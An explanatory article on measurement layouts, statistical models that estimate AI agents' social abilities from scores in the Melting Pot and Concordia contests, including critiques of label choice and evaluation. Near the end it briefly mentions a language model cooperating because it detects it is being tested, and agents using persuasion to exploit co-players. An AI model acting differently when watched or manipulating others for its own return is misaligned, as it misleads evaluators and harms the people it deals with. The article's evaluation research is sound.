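A contest such as Melting Pot produces scores from dozens of scenarios, many of which test several things at once. One agent may lose points for retaliating against accidents and another for ignoring local customs, yet both can finish with the same average. A *measurement layout* is a statistical model that estimates an agent's separate abilities from its scores. John Burden and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for AI systems in general, and researchers later applied it to the entries in both public contests.

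### From scores to abilities

The basic method has five steps:

1. Label each scenario with the demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following or persuasion. A demand can have a level, or it can simply be present or absent.
2. Give the agent an unknown ability for each demand.
3. Subtract the demand from the ability, and pass this margin through the logistic function σ, which multidimensional Elo also uses. A margin of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive margin gives nearly 1.
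4. Multiply the results for all the demands in a scenario to get the predicted score. Because of the multiplication, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.
5. Use Bayesian inference to find which abilities would explain the agent's actual scores. This starts with a range of possible profiles and gives more weight to those that make the scores likely.

Exam designers use a similar model, item response theory, to estimate both pupils' abilities and question difficulty from the answers. In a measurement layout, researchers set the demands of the tasks in advance and estimate only the abilities.

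Suppose that some scenarios demand reciprocity, some forgiveness and some both, always at level 1. Agent A has an ability of 3 for reciprocity and 0 for forgiveness, and agent B has the reverse. Each agent therefore has a margin of 2 on its stronger ability and −1 on its weaker one, which the logistic function turns into 0.88 and 0.27.

| | Reciprocity only | Forgiveness only | Both | Mean score |
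|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| **Agent B** | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The means are equal, so A and B would tie in a ranking by average score. But in a harder scenario that requires reciprocity at level 3 and no forgiveness, the layout predicts 0.50 for A and 0.05 for B.

An evaluator has to infer an agent's abilities from its scores. Suppose each ability can only be 0 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely before testing. An agent passes a scenario that demands reciprocity and fails one that demands both abilities. If the predicted score is the chance of passing, an agent with A's profile would produce this record with probability 0.88 × (1 − 0.24), or 0.67. The probability is 0.21 for B's profile, 0.20 for an agent strong in both abilities and 0.25 for one weak in both. After these two results, A's profile has a probability of 51%, and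 the others have between 15% and 19% each. Real layouts use the same calculation over a continuous range of abilities, so they give a margin of error for each ability.

This only works if different scenarios demand different combinations of abilities. If every scenario demanded both reciprocity and forgiveness, no amount of data could distinguish A from B.

### Predicting Melting Pot scores

Trivedi and colleagues fitted layouts to eight submissions from the 2023 contest, using one average score for each of the 51 hidden scenarios. They held back a tenth of the data for testing and repeated the procedure three times. They compared the layout's predictions of the held-back scores with the submission's plain average on the other scenarios and with predictions from XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost usually predicts well but does not produce a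 profile of abilities.

With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.042 for the plain average, 0.025 for the layout and 0.012 for XGBoost. The square roots of these, about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.11, give the typical errors. The labels therefore contain information about performance, and the layout uses only part of it. However, XGBoost had an advantage because it learned from all eight submissions, while each layout learned from only one.

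The eight errors listed for the plain average have a mean of 0.055, but the published mean is 0.042. The published mean would be right if the error of 0.120 for one weak submission were a misprint for 0.012. In that case, the layout did no better than the plain average for two submissions, that one and one other.

The profiles show some differences that can't be seen in the ranking. The winning submission had one of the lowest abilities in the prisoner's dilemma but did very well on the labels for visiting, defence and flexibility. A submission near the bottom of the ranking was the best at Allelopathic Harvest. But four of the eight abilities in this layout are just the names of the four games, and for those, readers could learn much the same from a table of average scores by game.

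### Were the top scorers more prosocial?

Tešić and colleagues concentrated on social demands and left out the games. They used 26 submissions and averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 scores for most submissions and 204 for the eight weaker ones. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with 16 demands. The team removed duplicates and kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and visiting.

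Their formula is simpler than the logistic one. Each ability is a number between 0 and 1, and each submission also has a *base chance*, which stands in for every demand that is absent:

predicted score = product over the seven demands of (the ability if the demand is present, the base chance if it is absent).

Tešić and colleagues found that the top scorers were not consistently more prosocial. Some lower-scoring submissions had clearly higher abilities for reciprocity and convention following than some higher-scoring ones. Teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly distinguished the submissions, perhaps because few scenarios demanded them. The top scorers did have higher base chances. The researchers conclude that leading submissions, including several that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

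The winning team's profile fits this account in one respect. Here are its best entry and two others, with scores predicted from the published estimates:

| | Reciprocity ability | Base chance | Predicted score with no demands | Predicted score with reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning entry** | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| **An entry from Team 5** | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| **Team 10's entry** | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

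When reciprocity is required, the winner's predicted score falls by half and the Team 5 entry's by only 12%, which puts Team 5 ahead. This is consistent with the winner's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which tended to defect.

The table also shows that the abilities are easy to misread. Team 10's entry has a much higher reciprocity ability than the winner, yet its predicted score is slightly lower even when reciprocity is the only demand. Its reciprocity ability is high because a demand for reciprocity only slightly lowers its score, which was already low.

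The evidence from base chances is weaker than it looks. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when a scenario makes no demands, but for such a scenario their formula multiplies it in seven times, so a base chance of 0.84 gives a predicted probability of 0.29. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so the base chance supplies most of the factors in a typical prediction. A submission with a high average score will therefore tend to get a high base chance, regardless of which scenarios it did well in. Comparing the submissions' actual scores in scenarios with and without social demands would be a more direct test.

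The winning team was strong in at least one social ability. Its three entries had visiting abilities of 0.97 or 0.98, the highest of all, while most of the others were between 0.5 and 0.75. They collected high returns as visitors, even though bots outnumbered them.

The layouts predicted scores better than the plain average for most submissions, though XGBoost and another flexible method were slightly more accurate. This was an easier test than predicting scores in new scenarios. Most submissions had 16 scores per scenario, and the training set had 653 scores, which is not a multiple of 16. At least one scenario must therefore have had scores in both the training and test sets, and a random split would have put scores from nearly every scenario in both. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because the 16 scores from one scenario are not independent tests of an ability.

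### Persuasion in the Concordia contest

In the 2024 contest for language-model agents, the organisers set the labels while designing the games, before seeing any entries, so they could not choose labels to suit the results. However, the layouts again used only the labels that went with lower scores. In a separate analysis, Smith and colleagues found that demands for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

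According to the layouts, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational-agent baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, that is, at recognising uncooperative acts and responding with suitable sanctions.

The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression, which adds up an effect for each label, and less well than XGBoost. For some agents, all three methods predicted scores less accurately than the agent's average score did. Smith and colleagues therefore published profiles only for agents whose layout explained at least 35% of the variation in the test scores. That makes the published profiles more trustworthy, but an evaluator who needs to assess every entrant can't leave out agents whose layouts fit poorly.

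The result on persuasion has a further difficulty, which is visible in the labels themselves:

| Substrate | Labels |
|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, convention following |
| **Pub Coordination** | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| **Haggling** | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
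| **State Formation** | Persuasion, negotiation |

Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion label. If each scenario has the labels of its substrate, the scenarios labelled for persuasion are exactly those outside Haggling. The best agents may well have been more persuasive, but they may equally have been better at something else that the other four games share, such as keeping track of several characters. The layouts also included a marker for each substrate, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

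### Who chooses the labels

Melting Pot has the same problem. The labels for teaching and sanctioning applied to identical sets of scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues kept only "teaching". The scores would have been the same under the name "sanctioning". Likewise, the ability they call "time pressure" could just as well be called "ostracism" or "partner choice". Readers will draw very different conclusions about an agent if they see that it is good at teaching rather than good at punishing.

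The designers can fix much of this. They can vary the demands independently, for example by writing haggling scenarios with and without a need for persuasion, and they can have several people label the scenarios without seeing one another's choices. They can also test the labels by predicting scores in scenarios or whole games that were not used to fit the layout. A large gap between the layout and XGBoost might mean that the demands interact in ways missing from the layout's formula.

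Even with better labels, an ability score would not show whether an agent uses that ability to cooperate or to exploit others. Both contests inferred abilities from the returns of the agents under test, so anything that raises those returns in a scenario labelled "persuasion" counts as persuasive ability. In the earlier strike example, an agent that persuades all four other workers to strike and then goes to work itself collects 7 points, while one that joins the strike collects 5. The layout would therefore give the strike-breaker the higher persuasive ability. Smith and colleagues define persuasion as convincing others "while maintaining cooperative intent", but returns contain no information about intent.

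The winning Melting Pot team's high ability as a visitor is open to the same doubt, because visitors can earn a lot either by fitting in with the bots or by taking what the bots have. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that social abilities can serve both purposes. Their example is the ability to make credible commitments, which helps an agent keep the peace but also makes its threats more effective.

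One remedy is to fit a second layout to a different outcome, such as the co-players' total return. An agent that persuades co-players to accept good deals should score well on both outcomes, while one that talks them into bad deals would score well only on its own return. Trivedi and colleagues recorded the bots' returns, so the data for this comparison exist for Melting Pot. As with any measure of effects on others, the evaluator would still have to decide which co-players to count and what baseline to compare their returns with.

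A profile also does not determine a winner. Agents A and B from the example above are each better at one ability, so the organisers of a contest with one prize have to decide how to weigh reciprocity against forgiveness. This is less of a problem for someone choosing an agent to use, who can weight each ability by how often it will be needed. If three quarters of the situations the agent will face require only reciprocity and the rest require only forgiveness, the layout predicts an average score of 0.73 for A and 0.42 for B. With the opposite mix, B is the better choice. An average score in a contest also depends on weights, but the organisers choose them.

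### Properties with a known effect

A related proposal is to start from properties of agents known to change how interactions turn out, instead of inferring abilities from contest scores. These properties include altruism, spite, keeping promises even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, judging whom to trust, punishing those who break norms, and being hard to exploit.

The proposal calls for two kinds of research. One measures how a property affects outcomes, ideally by changing only that property of the agent. For example, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues found in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) that language-model agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The other kind measures how strongly an agent has the property, using many different tasks. For instance, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions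 that test how language models reason about decisions when others can predict their choices.

Supporters of this approach doubt that behaviour in a few simple games can predict behaviour elsewhere. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in language models' training data, and rewording a game without changing its structure can alter their choices. A model may also cooperate because it detects that it is being tested, or because it fails to work out that defecting would benefit it. In the latter case, it might stop cooperating as it became more capable.

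This is one reason to separate what an agent *can* do from what it *tends* to do. An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so. Layouts fitted to returns can't separate the two, because an agent that could have exploited a bot but chose not to gets the same low score as one that didn't know how.

The effect of a property can also depend on who else is playing. A more forgiving tit for tat recovers sooner from mistakes with a cooperative co-player but lets a permanent defector earn more, so research on forgiveness would have to include both kinds of co-player. The effect can also depend on the agent's other properties, since forgiveness is less risky for an agent that can tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

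No list of properties is likely to be complete, and the results could change if researchers defined the properties differently. Whole games are still useful for checking the list and its definitions. Researchers could measure each agent's properties separately, predict how a group of agents will manage a fishery, and then run the game. If agents that test as forgiving, trustworthy and hard to exploit still empty the fishery, the researchers have either measured a property badly or left out one that matters.
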